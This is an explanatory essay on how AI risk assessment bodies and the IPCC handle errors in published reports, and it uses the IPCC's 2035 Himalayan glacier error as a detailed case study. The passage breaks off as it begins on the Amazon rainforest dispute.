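# Correcting errors in AI risk assessments: errata, interim updates and public acknowledgement

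## Who assesses AI risk and how their reports are made

An assessment body reviews existing evidence for decision-makers and reports the state of knowledge, without doing the research itself. Governments use such bodies when the literature on a subject is too large, technical and disputed for a ministry to review alone. Climate science has had one since 1988, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Artificial intelligence now has two with an international mandate. The older is the International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

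People who summarise a large literature under a deadline make mistakes. The IPCC's best-known mistake is the false statement, in a 2007 report, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The episode led the IPCC to write a procedure for handling alleged errors. The usual correction is an erratum, a published notice of what was wrong and what replaces it. Before a body can issue one, it has to know who may change the text. That depends on who wrote the report and who approved it, and the three bodies differ considerably on both points.

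### From outline to publication

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) is the fullest written account of how to make an assessment. Work starts with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether they want the report and set its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected group of scientists chooses the authors, considering geography, gender and range of views as well as expertise.

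IPCC authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research, and outside experts comment on it, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a revised draft together for at least eight more weeks. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot have written or reviewed the material and who advise the authors on the final version. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC posts the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies on its website. Anyone who later finds an error can check whether a reviewer had already pointed it out.

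The literature cut-off is the date after which a report's authors no longer consider new studies. For the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025, and the edition came out on 3 February 2026, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted. That two-month gap is short by the standards of climate assessment, where a full cycle takes six to seven years according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. In AI, though, a new model released within two months can make a statement about what models can do out of date. A stated cut-off date lets readers see that such a statement was right when the authors wrote it. In the statement that opens its report, the UN panel gives no cut-off date and says only that the text reflects the best evidence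 available at publication.

Many officials will read only the first pages of an assessment. IPCC authors write a short summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. For its Synthesis Report, which brings the separate volumes together, the IPCC plans a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of thirty to fifty. Both AI bodies publish an executive summary instead, and governments do not vote on its wording.

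### The IPCC: governments own the summary, authors the chapters

The IPCC's members are countries, whose representatives meet in plenary as the Panel. Under the Panel, three Working Groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each group produces one volume of the main assessment. An elected Bureau provides scientific leadership, co-chairs run each Working Group, and lead authors write the chapters.

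The IPCC has three levels of government endorsement for these texts. *Approval*, the strictest, means that delegates have discussed and agreed the wording line by line, and it applies to summaries for policymakers. *Adoption* goes section by section and applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report. *Acceptance* applies to the chapters and means only that delegates consider the material comprehensive, objective and balanced. The cover of a Working Group's volume must state that the group accepted the report but that it was "not approved in detail".

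These terms determine who is responsible for errors. The lead authors answer for the content of their chapters. The governments of the Working Group answer for the summary they approved, and the full Panel can note disagreements with it but cannot change it. After acceptance, the authors may correct grammar and make minor edits to a chapter. They may make other changes only to make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing. A false date or wrong figure found in a chapter two years later may have no bearing on the summary, so this rule does not fit it. The IPCC has a separate protocol for such errors, annexed to its procedures.

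Governments find it harder to disown a summary after arguing over and approving every line. In Oweke's account, this process is slow, and approval has become harder to reach as climate change has become more politicised. Approval also makes the summary a negotiated document, so a correction may change a compromise as well as a fact.

### The International AI Safety Report: the Chair decides

After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition on 29 January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Between editions, the team issues shorter key updates on selected topics.

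Bengio, the Chair, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Subject experts from outside the team reviewed early drafts of the second edition. A consolidated draft then went to a group of senior researchers, to civil society organisations and companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and to an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members are nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only.

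The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the founding rules. The Chair has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments, should meet at least twice while a report is in preparation. If the members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. In the IPCC, by contrast, a government that objects to a sentence in a summary can hold up the summary's approval.

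Britain's other roles are administrative and legal. The secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and includes staff from Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright in the full reports and key updates, as the second update from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) shows. This does not give the government editorial control, and it states on its page for the first edition, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that neither industry nor governments influenced the content.

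Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the report's content and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report. These statements could conflict if the writers disagreed about an alleged error. The Chair would then have the better claim, because the 2024 rules give him the final say on wording. But those rules cover only the interim version and the January 2025 edition, and they call for a review before any further report. The notice page for the rules, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists changes up to July 2025, and the only one after first publication is a new list of advisory panel members.

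### The UN panel: forty members and a broad consensus

The General Assembly created the UN panel on 26 August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the membership at 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not join. An open call drew over 2,600 applications, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

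Bengio therefore holds a leading post in both AI bodies, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. People who judge an alleged error in one report may well have worked on the other.

The panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, only four months after the panel first met, which helps to explain why the first report is preliminary. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel is preparing its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

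In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's members take responsibility for the report's content and publication and claim full discretion over what went into it. The report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The UN holds the copyright, and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which also includes people from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. However, the UN says in the FAQ that it does not review or approve the panel's findings.

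Before the General Assembly voted, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a separate Advisory Council to secure political support. The council could have amended the annual report, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment. The General Assembly chose not to include this step in the resolution. Governments hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and receive the finished report.

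A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it remained unclear whether states could filter the panel's output, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. Neither the resolution nor the members' own statement provides for approval by governments, which largely answers the question of formal control, but no document can rule out informal pressure.

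The critics have a stronger case when they ask how members who disagree reach conclusions, and what threshold counts as consensus. The panel had not published a method for this. If thirty members wanted to withdraw a sentence and ten wanted to keep it, "broad consensus" would not settle whether it stays. The gap goes back to the resolution, which contains no rules of procedure because, according to Oweke, governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. In the IPCC, the plenary of governments decides such rules, whereas the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to draw up their own.

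### What the AI bodies have published about corrections

The founding documents of the two AI bodies contain no rule for correcting a published report. The 2024 principles for the International AI Safety Report cover timing, organisation and disputes during drafting, and stop at the near-final version. The UK Government described the principles, when it announced them, as inspired by best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC. The omission is a little surprising, because the IPCC had already had an error protocol for more than ten years.

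The front matter and introduction of the second edition also have no errata rule, though they give a secretariat address for enquiries about the publication. The closest thing to a correction log (a public, dated list of every change made to a report after publication) is the update list on the government's page for the first edition. It has two entries, one for the publication itself and one for the addition of translated summaries in February 2025. The government has since withdrawn that page and sends readers to the report's own website for updates and future editions. Any erratum would now appear there, and the site may have a correction notice, which the founding documents lack.

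Copies elsewhere give little more information about changes to the report. The preprint entry for Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), dated 24 February, lists a single version. The launch press release has a better record of its own changes than the report does. The copy carried by the Australian news agency AAP includes a note about a link in its first paragraph.

The resolution and the FAQ for the UN panel also contain nothing about corrections. On 1 July 2026, the home page menu of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed the report, the members, a timeline, the FAQ and resources, but not errata, and the page's contact link led to the general contact page of the United Nations. The members do promise to update the report progressively during the year, and they write that in such a fast-moving field "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".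 That promise covers new evidence but leaves open what happens to a sentence that was already wrong on the day of publication.

Tucker and colleagues propose five reforms for the UN panel, including declarations of interest and pooled funding, but not an errata procedure. Such a procedure would be one of the easier reforms to add. The IPCC needed a session of governments to amend its procedures, whereas the resolution does not require the UN panel to seek anyone's approval. A written rule would also outlast the present members, whose terms end in 2029, and help their successors deal with a report they did not write. It would have to cover translations too. The web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the full text in English and French and the executive summary in six languages, so one wrong figure in the summary would require six corrections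 on that page alone.

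## The 2035 glacier error and how the IPCC responded

The IPCC had no written procedure for handling alleged errors when it made its best-known mistake. In April 2007 it published the second volume of its Fourth Assessment Report, Working Group II's assessment of the impacts of climate change. According to page 493, in the chapter on Asia, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate, and their total area would likely shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. The only source cited was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF.

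A careful reader could have spotted the error without opening that source. According to the passage, the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, yet still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. They actually cover about 33,000, so the passage's starting area was some fifteen times too large, and even its projection for 2035 was three times the real figure.

### How 2350 became 2035

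In Yale Climate Connections, Bidisha Banerjee and George Collins, two graduate students at Yale, compared the IPCC's wording with earlier texts. They traced the second sentence to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who expected the Earth's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350.

On 30 April 1999 the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* ran an article by Mridula Chettri that quoted Kotlyakov's sentence with the date changed to 2035. The new context also made the sentence seem to be about the Himalayas. Chettri quoted a separate forecast that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely be gone by 2035, which she attributed to a study for the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The study's only credited author was the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. The commission never published it, and Banerjee and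 Collins found nothing in it resembling the quotation. In AFP's *UN climate panel admits Himalaya glacier data "poorly substantiated"* (2010), Hasnain denied having given the date but acknowledged suggesting that many of the glaciers could disappear by mid-century. It remains unclear whether the 2035 in the forecast came from the misprint in the Kotlyakov quotation or from a misheard remark.

Later in 1999 the journalist Fred Pearce interviewed Hasnain for *New Scientist*. Pearce had read Chettri's article, and his piece included the 2035 date. WWF cited Pearce in 2005, and the IPCC cited WWF. Most newspapers traced the error through this chain of citations.

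Banerjee and Collins think that the IPCC took the text directly from *Down to Earth*. The figure of 500,000 square kilometres does not appear in the WWF report. The chapter's table of retreating glaciers matches Chettri's almost exactly, down to the order of the rows, and repeats an arithmetic error that two people could hardly have made independently. The Pindari Glacier retreated 2,840 metres in the 121 years from 1845 to 1966, or about 23 metres a year. Chettri's table and the IPCC's both give 135 metres a year, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121, while the WWF report gives the correct rate.

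The WWF citation was added last. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010) reports that it was in neither the first draft nor the second. Banerjee and Collins speculate that one author pasted in Chettri's text as working notes and that its source then got lost. A colleague under pressure to add references may have attached the WWF report because it covered a similar subject. If so, anyone who followed the citation would have found that the report contained only half of what it was cited for.

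Kotlyakov's date of 2350 and his area figures applied to glaciers worldwide. Some press accounts treated 2350 as the true date for the Himalayas, but changing 2035 to 2350 would have replaced one false statement about the region with another.

### The reviewers' comments

Six experts reviewed the first draft of the section without criticising the paragraph, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), an outside review of the IPCC's procedures. The Council's committee reconstructed the process from the published comments and replies.

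The second draft drew twelve comments from experts and four from governments. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed the contradiction between the two sentences and wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The writing team noted that it had "missed to clarify this one" and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large Karakoram glaciers in the west, which measurements suggested were expanding, and recommended papers on the subject. The team replied that it could not get hold of them and would consider them for the final version. However, the Working Group I volume and another section of the same Asia chapter both cite at least one of Fowler's papers.

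Japan asked twice about the probabilities, since IPCC authors use fixed terms for them. The team responded by inserting "likely" before "shrink". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability above 66 per cent, so the revision attached a formal probability to an impossible figure. Another reviewer pointed out that a table of Himalayan glaciers could not show that they were retreating faster than glaciers elsewhere. The team replied "Revised the section" and changed nothing. Banerjee and Collins found that the team reported a revision in response to eight comments but left the draft text unchanged in five of those cases.

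Clair Hanson, of the IPCC unit that supported Working Group II, remarked that the whole section had only one reference. Her complaint may have done some harm, because the team then added two more, including the WWF report.

The Indian government objected to what the draft summary for policymakers said about the glaciers, calling it "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a reference or should be removed. The writers cut the boxes containing such regional material and shortened the text, and the published summary did not contain the 2035 claim. India had strong influence over the summary, because governments had to approve it, but not over the chapter, where the writers did not apply the objection to the same claim.

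The Council judged that the authors failed to consider thoughtful comments and that the review editors failed to make sure they did. It also faulted the authors for too loosely evaluating a source that was not peer-reviewed. IPCC rules allowed such sources but required authors to check their quality and flag them in the reference list. The Council searched the Fourth Assessment Report and found few that were flagged.

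### Kaser's warning

Someone else may have warned of the error before publication. *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010) reported that Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck and a lead author in Working Group I, said he had told colleagues about the mistake in late 2006, some months before the volume came out. Kaser called the claim "as wrong as can be wrong" and estimated that the glaciers could vanish by 2035 only if they lost ice twenty times as fast, which would take a warming of at least 12 degrees Celsius.

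Kaser told AFP that the people working on the Asia chapter did not react. The lead author, Murari Lal, disputed this. According to the *Daily Mail*, as quoted in *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, Kaser said he had written to Lal urging him to withdraw the claim. Lal replied that he had received no such letter and that Kaser had not contacted any other author of the chapter.

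The two accounts cannot both be complete, and nobody seems to have produced the letter. The review file does not settle the matter, because the two expert comments that the Council linked to the false statement came from Saltz and Fowler. When a warning is private, only the recipient has to act on it. A formal comment would at least have required the authors to reply in writing, although, as Saltz found, they could still leave the text unchanged.

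Kaser said glaciologists missed the paragraph because they were focused on the Working Group I volume on physical science, which came out in February 2007 and was "much more attractive" to them. He said the Asia chapter's authors might have been good hydrologists or botanists but knew no glaciology.

### From the first press report to the first admission

The false date stood for more than two and a half years. Four glaciologists later wrote in a letter to *Science* that people had often repeated it in good faith, including the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010). Pachauri told reporters that he had never used the figure in any of his talks, so both accounts can be true only if he repeated it elsewhere.

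In November 2009 the Indian government endorsed a paper by the glaciologist V. K. Raina, who concluded that the Himalayan glaciers would need more than 300 years to melt substantially. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011) reports that Pachauri dismissed the paper as "voodoo science" and called the environment minister Jairam Ramesh's support for it "extremely arrogant". Ramesh was right to doubt how fast the glaciers were vanishing, but he also held that no conclusive evidence linked their melting to global warming, which put him at odds with the IPCC's main findings. Pachauri rejected all of this as "unsubstantiated research". After that, admitting an error about the glaciers would also look like a concession to Ramesh.

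Specialists were already checking the claim. The computer file of Hasnain's unpublished study dates from 23 November 2009, when Kaser apparently scanned it at the request of Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University in Canada. Cogley credited the Texas state climatologist, John Nielsen-Gammon, with alerting him to the errors. The dispute then reached the press in the weeks around the Copenhagen climate summit.

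| Date | Step | Days since the BBC's first report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2009 | BBC News first reports the dispute | 0 |
| 17 January 2010 | The *Sunday Times* traces the date to WWF and *New Scientist* | 43 |
| 18 January | Pachauri promises a position within "two or three days" | 44 |
| 19 January | Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, an IPCC vice-chair, calls the date an error | 45 |
| 20 January | The IPCC issues its statement | 46 |
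| 23 January | Pachauri speaks of "a regrettable error" | 49 |

The BBC had already reported the physical argument against the date in December. Jeffrey Kargel of the University of Arizona, one of the four who wrote to *Science*, explained that the ice was 200 to 300 metres thick or more, so even thinning by two metres a year would remove only 50 metres in 25 years. In the letter, he and his colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as between 1960 and 1999. The IPCC's own glaciologists could have confirmed this quickly. One of them, Kaser, also signed the letter.

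The IPCC's response time depends heavily on where the count begins. Carbon Brief credits the *Sunday Times* with breaking the story, and the IPCC responded within three days of that article. Its leaders had taken 44 days to react to the scientific objection and the BBC's reports, but they reacted almost at once to a scandal in a major newspaper. Pachauri met the deadline he set himself on 18 January, and he could presumably have set one in December.

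On 19 January the two leaders gave conflicting accounts of whether the IPCC had made an error. Van Ypersele told the BBC that the date was a mistake and that the IPCC would review it (Black, 2010, *Climate body admits glacier error*). Pachauri, at an energy summit in Abu Dhabi, spoke of an error only hypothetically: "Theoretically, let's say we slipped up on one number". He said that the IPCC was still looking into where the information came from and whether it was accurate.

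### What the statement conceded

The statement that IPCC (2010) issued on 20 January in the name of its Chair, Vice-Chairs and Working Group Co-chairs is barely a page long. The leaders first quoted a passage from the Synthesis Report, which concluded that widespread losses of ice would accelerate during the century and reduce the water supply of regions below the major mountain ranges. They called this conclusion "robust, appropriate, and entirely consistent with the underlying science" before turning to the mistaken paragraph in the Asia chapter.

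They conceded that the paragraph "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were receding and when they would disappear, and that the IPCC's standards of evidence had not been properly applied in drafting it. They expressed regret for "the poor application of well-established IPCC procedures in this instance" and promised to follow those procedures.

The IPCC leaders' statement does not mention the year 2035 or use the words "error", "mistake" or "wrong". A poorly substantiated estimate can still turn out to be right, so a reader who knew only this statement could not have told that the glaciers were in no danger of vanishing by 2035. In a letter that *Science* put online the same day, Cogley and colleagues wrote that the claim "is wrong". The leaders expressed regret about how the authors had worked, but they did not tell governments in South Asia that a forecast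 about their water was false.

They also said the problem had "recently come to our attention", 46 days after the BBC's report and, if Kaser's account is right, more than three years after his warning. Some of the people who signed had not run the earlier assessment, though. Chris Field, for example, took over Working Group II only in 2008.

The IPCC's statement did not give a corrected date. A reader commenting on RealClimate's post of the previous day had asked for a more accurate time frame and suggested 2050 or 2100. The IPCC's leaders could not simply have looked up the answer, because the Working Group I volume gave projections for glaciers as a whole, mainly to estimate sea-level rise, and no date for the Himalayas. They could have written that no reliable date existed. The passage they quoted from the Synthesis Report gives some of the missing information, but its only reference to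 timing is "throughout the 21st century".

The leaders were most precise in a footnote, where they placed the faulty text in the second paragraph of section 10.6.2 and disclosed that part of that paragraph also appeared in box TS.6 of the Technical Summary. Even sympathetic writers missed the text in the box. In February, RealClimate (2010) described the repair as deleting two sentences on page 493. In September, Berini (2010) stated in *Himalayan Glaciers* that the claim was not in the Technical Summary. A full repair would also have had to cover the box and the wrong rate for the Pindari Glacier in the table.

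The IPCC's leaders announced no erratum, and the chapter did not change straight away. Banerjee and Collins noted in February 2010 that readers could still download section 10.6.2 with no sign that a paragraph was faulty. Someone who had missed the news would still have read there that the glaciers could be gone in 25 years.

The public learnt the details from the critics. In AP's *UN climate report riddled with errors on glaciers* (2010), Cogley listed five mistakes in the section: the date, the area, the Pindari arithmetic, the attribution of the whole paragraph to WWF, and the claim that Himalayan glaciers were receding faster than any others, when they were melting at about the same rate. The IPCC's text mentioned the rate and the date in general terms and did not explain the others.

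Three days later, Pachauri spoke more plainly. At a press conference in New Delhi, he called the forecast "a regrettable error", according to Nair (2010), in *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'*, and blamed it on a failure to follow procedures diligently. He refused to resign. He also credited the forecast with creating "heightened awareness" of the threat to the glaciers. This remark was unfortunate because it gave critics who suspected the IPCC of exaggerating for effect a quotation in which its chairman seemed to welcome the effect.

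### The InterAcademy Council on the response

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of twelve experts, chaired by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, reported that August. Most of its findings concern how the IPCC prepares reports, and it gives its verdict on the glacier affair in the section on communications.

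The Council found the response slow and unclear. The IPCC issued its official statement more than a month after the press had widely publicised the error, and in it "did not state whether an error, in fact, had occurred" or whether an erratum would follow. Many respondents to the Council's questionnaire also named slow and inadequate replies to reported errors as a major weakness of the IPCC.

The IPCC's leaders gave the Council two reasons for the delay. The lead communications post in the secretariat was vacant, and relations had broken down between the secretariat and the Fourth Assessment's Working Groups and support units, which had disbanded. The permanent secretariat of ten people could not answer for a chapter on Asia by itself. Because the IPCC dissolves its author teams when a report is finished, the people who know how a paragraph was written may have no further duties when someone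 questions it.

Both reasons help to explain why the statement took 46 days, but not its wording. The Chair, the Vice-Chairs and the Co-chairs of the Working Groups put their names to a text that avoided the word "error" the day after one of them had used it in comments to the BBC. A press officer might have advised them to be clearer, but they themselves decided to admit only to poor procedure.

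The IPCC was also partly responsible for the vacancy. One of its task groups recommended hiring a communications expert in 2003, but the first one didn't start until 2006. In 2005 the IPCC commissioned a communications strategy from a consulting firm, which proposed a process for answering media comments in an appropriate tone and recommended authorizing several people to speak. Rules like these would have been useful in January 2010, when two leaders gave different answers on the same day.

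According to the Council, the IPCC responded faster to claims of other errors in the same report, either explaining why the press was wrong or acknowledging the mistake. One of the articles the Council cites for this is a *Sunday Times* story of 24 January 2010, four days after the glacier statement, when the whole organisation was already on alert. The quicker replies show that the IPCC could answer within days once it was paying attention, but not that it would have done so in early December.

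The Council recommended a senior press officer, a plan for rapid replies, and a small Executive Committee that could approve minor corrections between the yearly meetings of governments. It believed that not having these had put the IPCC's reputation at risk unnecessarily.

### One paragraph in three thousand pages

The IPCC's defenders argued that the error was small relative to the whole report. Van Ypersele could not see how one mistake in 3,000 pages could damage the rest. RealClimate pointed out that the claim was in neither the summary for policymakers nor the Synthesis Report, so it could not be called central. A second RealClimate post added that the proper account of glaciers was in the Working Group I volume, which had a valid 45-page chapter on snow and ice.

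The people who had exposed the mistake still supported the IPCC's work as a whole. Cogley told AP that he trusted the great bulk of it as much as before. *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly* (Kargel 2010), a message to fellow glaciologists, called the passage "a paragraph comedy of errors" in an otherwise very accurate document. Kaser considered the core evidence incontrovertible. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency reviewed the regional statements in the Working Group II volume in 2010 and found that the report's key findings stood. This defence is sound on whether humans are warming the planet, because the evidence for that did not depend on when the Himalayan glaciers would melt.

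It is weaker as an account of how much the error mattered. A report's length is little guide to which page a reader needs. A water ministry in Delhi or Kathmandu would have turned to the chapter on Asia, where the date was one of the most alarming claims. RealClimate conceded that the claim had received attention in the Indian press, although its writers had not known of it until December 2009. Its point about Working Group I also counts against the IPCC, because one volume of the assessment had the glaciology right and the next relied on a magazine.

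Defenders also implied that the paragraph was an isolated slip, but the evidence is mixed. According to AP, Roger Pielke Jr., a science policy scholar at the University of Colorado, said that the errors pointed to a "systematic breakdown in IPCC procedures" and that there could be more mistakes. A year later, Carbon Brief reported that after rigorous checking the glacier claim was still the only substantial error in the 938-page volume, which is a good result for a text that people had been searching for faults. The Council, however, found that the Working Group II summary gave "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them, and that some were worded too vaguely to be refuted. Checking for false dates and figures would not catch these problems.

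## Sorting a reported problem: error, outdated finding, disagreement or false alarm

The glacier complaint was easy to classify once someone looked at it, because a few lines of arithmetic showed that the date was impossible, but most complaints are harder to classify. In 2010 PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, invited Dutch experts to report possible errors in the regional chapters of the same Working Group II volume. It received about 40 submissions within a month, mostly about a different volume. Only two qualified for its review according to PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), or three according to its web page on the study. PBL published every submission along with its reply.

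Whoever receives a complaint needs to know which sentence it is about. When Roger Pielke Jr. complained about the IPCC's account of disaster losses, the IPCC asked him to state the alleged error specifically, according to Pielke (2012). He later called the IPCC's decision "laughable", but the request was sensible, because nobody can check a complaint about the slant of a whole chapter the way they can check a date.

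The body next checks whether the sentence was wrong when it was published. If it was, the body asks whether the writers could have known. If it was right, either later evidence has made it outdated, the critic weighs the same evidence differently, or the critic is mistaken.

| Class | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable error | Wrong at publication, and the authors could have known | Erratum |
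| Inherited error | Wrong at publication because the source was wrong | Erratum if the report's own conclusion changes, otherwise a dated note |
| Outdated finding | Right on the evidence at the cut-off, but later evidence has overtaken it | Update, with the original text left in place |
| Difference of judgement | Both sides accept the facts and weigh them differently | Published reply |
| False alarm | The statement is right and the complaint is mistaken | Published explanation with the evidence |

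Two mistakes in the 2007 volume show the difference between the first two classes. The Africa chapter projected that anchovy fisheries off the continent's west coast would become 50 to 60 per cent less productive. PBL found that the cited study had projected a 50 to 60 per cent fall in extreme wind and turbulence, and had not quantified the effect on the fish. The authors misread a correct source, so they could have avoided the error.

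The Europe chapter gave the share of the Netherlands below sea level as 55 per cent. The correct figure is 26 per cent, and a further 29 per cent is at risk of flooding from rivers. PBL, the agency that later reviewed the IPCC's work, had supplied this text. The IPCC's *Errata* (2012) for Working Group II correct each mistake, with a new sentence on wind and turbulence and with "at risk of flooding" in place of "below sea level".

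### Hard cases for the IPCC's definition

In its error protocol, which dates from 2011, the IPCC (2013) accepts only errors "of fact or accuracy" that its authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote the report. It excludes knowledge that became available after the literature cut-off, new interpretations of the evidence, and differences of opinion with the authors. But it also accepts complaints about mistakes of sourcing, interpretation, analysis or assessment that result from errors of fact or accuracy. A complaint may therefore qualify if it identifies a wrong interpretation but not if it offers a new one, and the critic and the authors will often disagree about which it does. In its current factsheet, revised in January 2024, the IPCC repeats the exclusion of new interpretations but doesn't mention differences of opinion, probably just for brevity, since the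 factsheet refers readers to the protocol for details.

An AI assessment might cite a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for comparing models, whose makers discover after the assessment's cut-off that many of its answer keys are wrong. The assessment's authors could not have known this, so under the IPCC's definition they have nothing to correct. An update does not quite fit either, because updates are meant for advances in knowledge, and this score never measured what people thought it did.

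It is best to treat this as an inherited error. In practice, the IPCC has allowed errata in more cases than its definition suggests. In April 2014 a newspaper reported errors in papers by the economist Richard Tol that Working Group II had cited. In its reply, which the website Skeptical Science reproduces, the IPCC said that an error in a cited publication can also lead to an erratum. The right remedy depends on how the assessment used the score. If the assessment only reported it, a note is enough. If the score was the basis for concluding that models can do a certain kind of work, that conclusion has lost its support and needs an erratum.

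Dates can also make a reported problem hard to classify. The IPCC refers to the time of writing and the literature cut-off as if they were the same. A flaw that became public in January 2026 would have fallen between the second International AI Safety Report's cut-off and its publication. It seems fair to call the error avoidable if the writers knew of the flaw while they could still add a warning. The UN panel gives no cut-off date, so nobody can apply this test properly to its preliminary report.

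A single failed forecast does not show that its probability was wrong. IPCC authors, for example, expect some of the outcomes they call "likely" not to happen. An assessment body can only judge its forecasts in groups. If thirty independent statements each have an 80 per cent chance of being right, about six should fail. The odds against fifteen or more failing are over 4,000 to one, so that many failures would suggest the probabilities were too high. But forecasts in the same report share assumptions and tend to fail together, so a run of failures is weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The body should record a failed forecast in its next update and issue an erratum only if the authors miscalculated the probability or ignored evidence they had.

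A summary can mislead even when every statement in it is true. PBL found no significant errors in 32 conclusions about regional impacts in the summary of the Synthesis Report, but it did find that they tended to single out negative impacts. The authors considered these the most relevant to policymakers, and governments had implicitly agreed. PBL did not call this an error, but it recommended that the next report have separate sections for the full range of impacts and for the worst risks.

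Choosing which facts to include is a matter of judgement, but leaving out a qualification is an inaccuracy if the omission changes what a fact means. A table in the Latin America chapter of an IPCC report listed population figures under the heading "With climate change", which readers could take as the total number of people short of water. The figures were actually the net number of people whose water shortage would get worse. They were correct, but the heading was misleading, so the IPCC issued an erratum for it, the caption and the footnotes. A practical check is to compare a summary sentence with the passage it summarises and ask whether the passage would surprise a careful reader of the summary.

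An assessment can give a finding too high a confidence level. The IPCC's Working Group II summary for policymakers stated with "high confidence" that in some African countries "yields from rain-fed agriculture could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". On the IPCC's scale, high confidence means about eight chances in ten of being correct. The academies' review committee found that the statement rested on a small number of unpublished studies. It also pointed out that the words "up to" arguably make the statement certain to be true, since they cover any reduction from zero to 50%. Actual yields in 2020 therefore could not settle whether it was correct.

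The IPCC's own guidance is a better test. Authors were supposed to use the confidence scale only where there was much evidence and high agreement. Here there was little evidence, and the authors knew it at the time. This looks like an avoidable error under the IPCC's definition, because the authors did not follow the rule. If they had followed it but found the studies more convincing than a critic did, it would have been a difference of judgement.

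The IPCC's *Errata* (2013) for the Synthesis Report instead leaves the 50 per cent figure unchanged and adds the words "as a consequence of climate variability and change" after it in both places where it appears. The line was in a table of projected impacts, so readers would have attributed the whole loss to climate change, when ordinary swings in the weather account for part of it. As of December 2012, the Working Group II errata had no entries for that volume's summary for policymakers, so its "high confidence" also stood. Confidence levels can be corrected, since the same list raises one in the Europe chapter from "high" to "very high".

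### The Amazon rainforest affair

On 31 January 2010, eleven days after the IPCC's statement on the glaciers, the *Sunday Times* accused it of a second blunder. According to Hot Topic's *Sunday Times apologises for “Amazongate” misinformation*, the newspaper said the IPCC's claim that up to 40 per cent of the Amazon rainforest could be sensitive to changes in rainfall was "unsubstantiated". The case superficially resembled the glacier one, since the IPCC had again cited a WWF report, this time on forest fires, by Andrew Rowell and Peter Moore.

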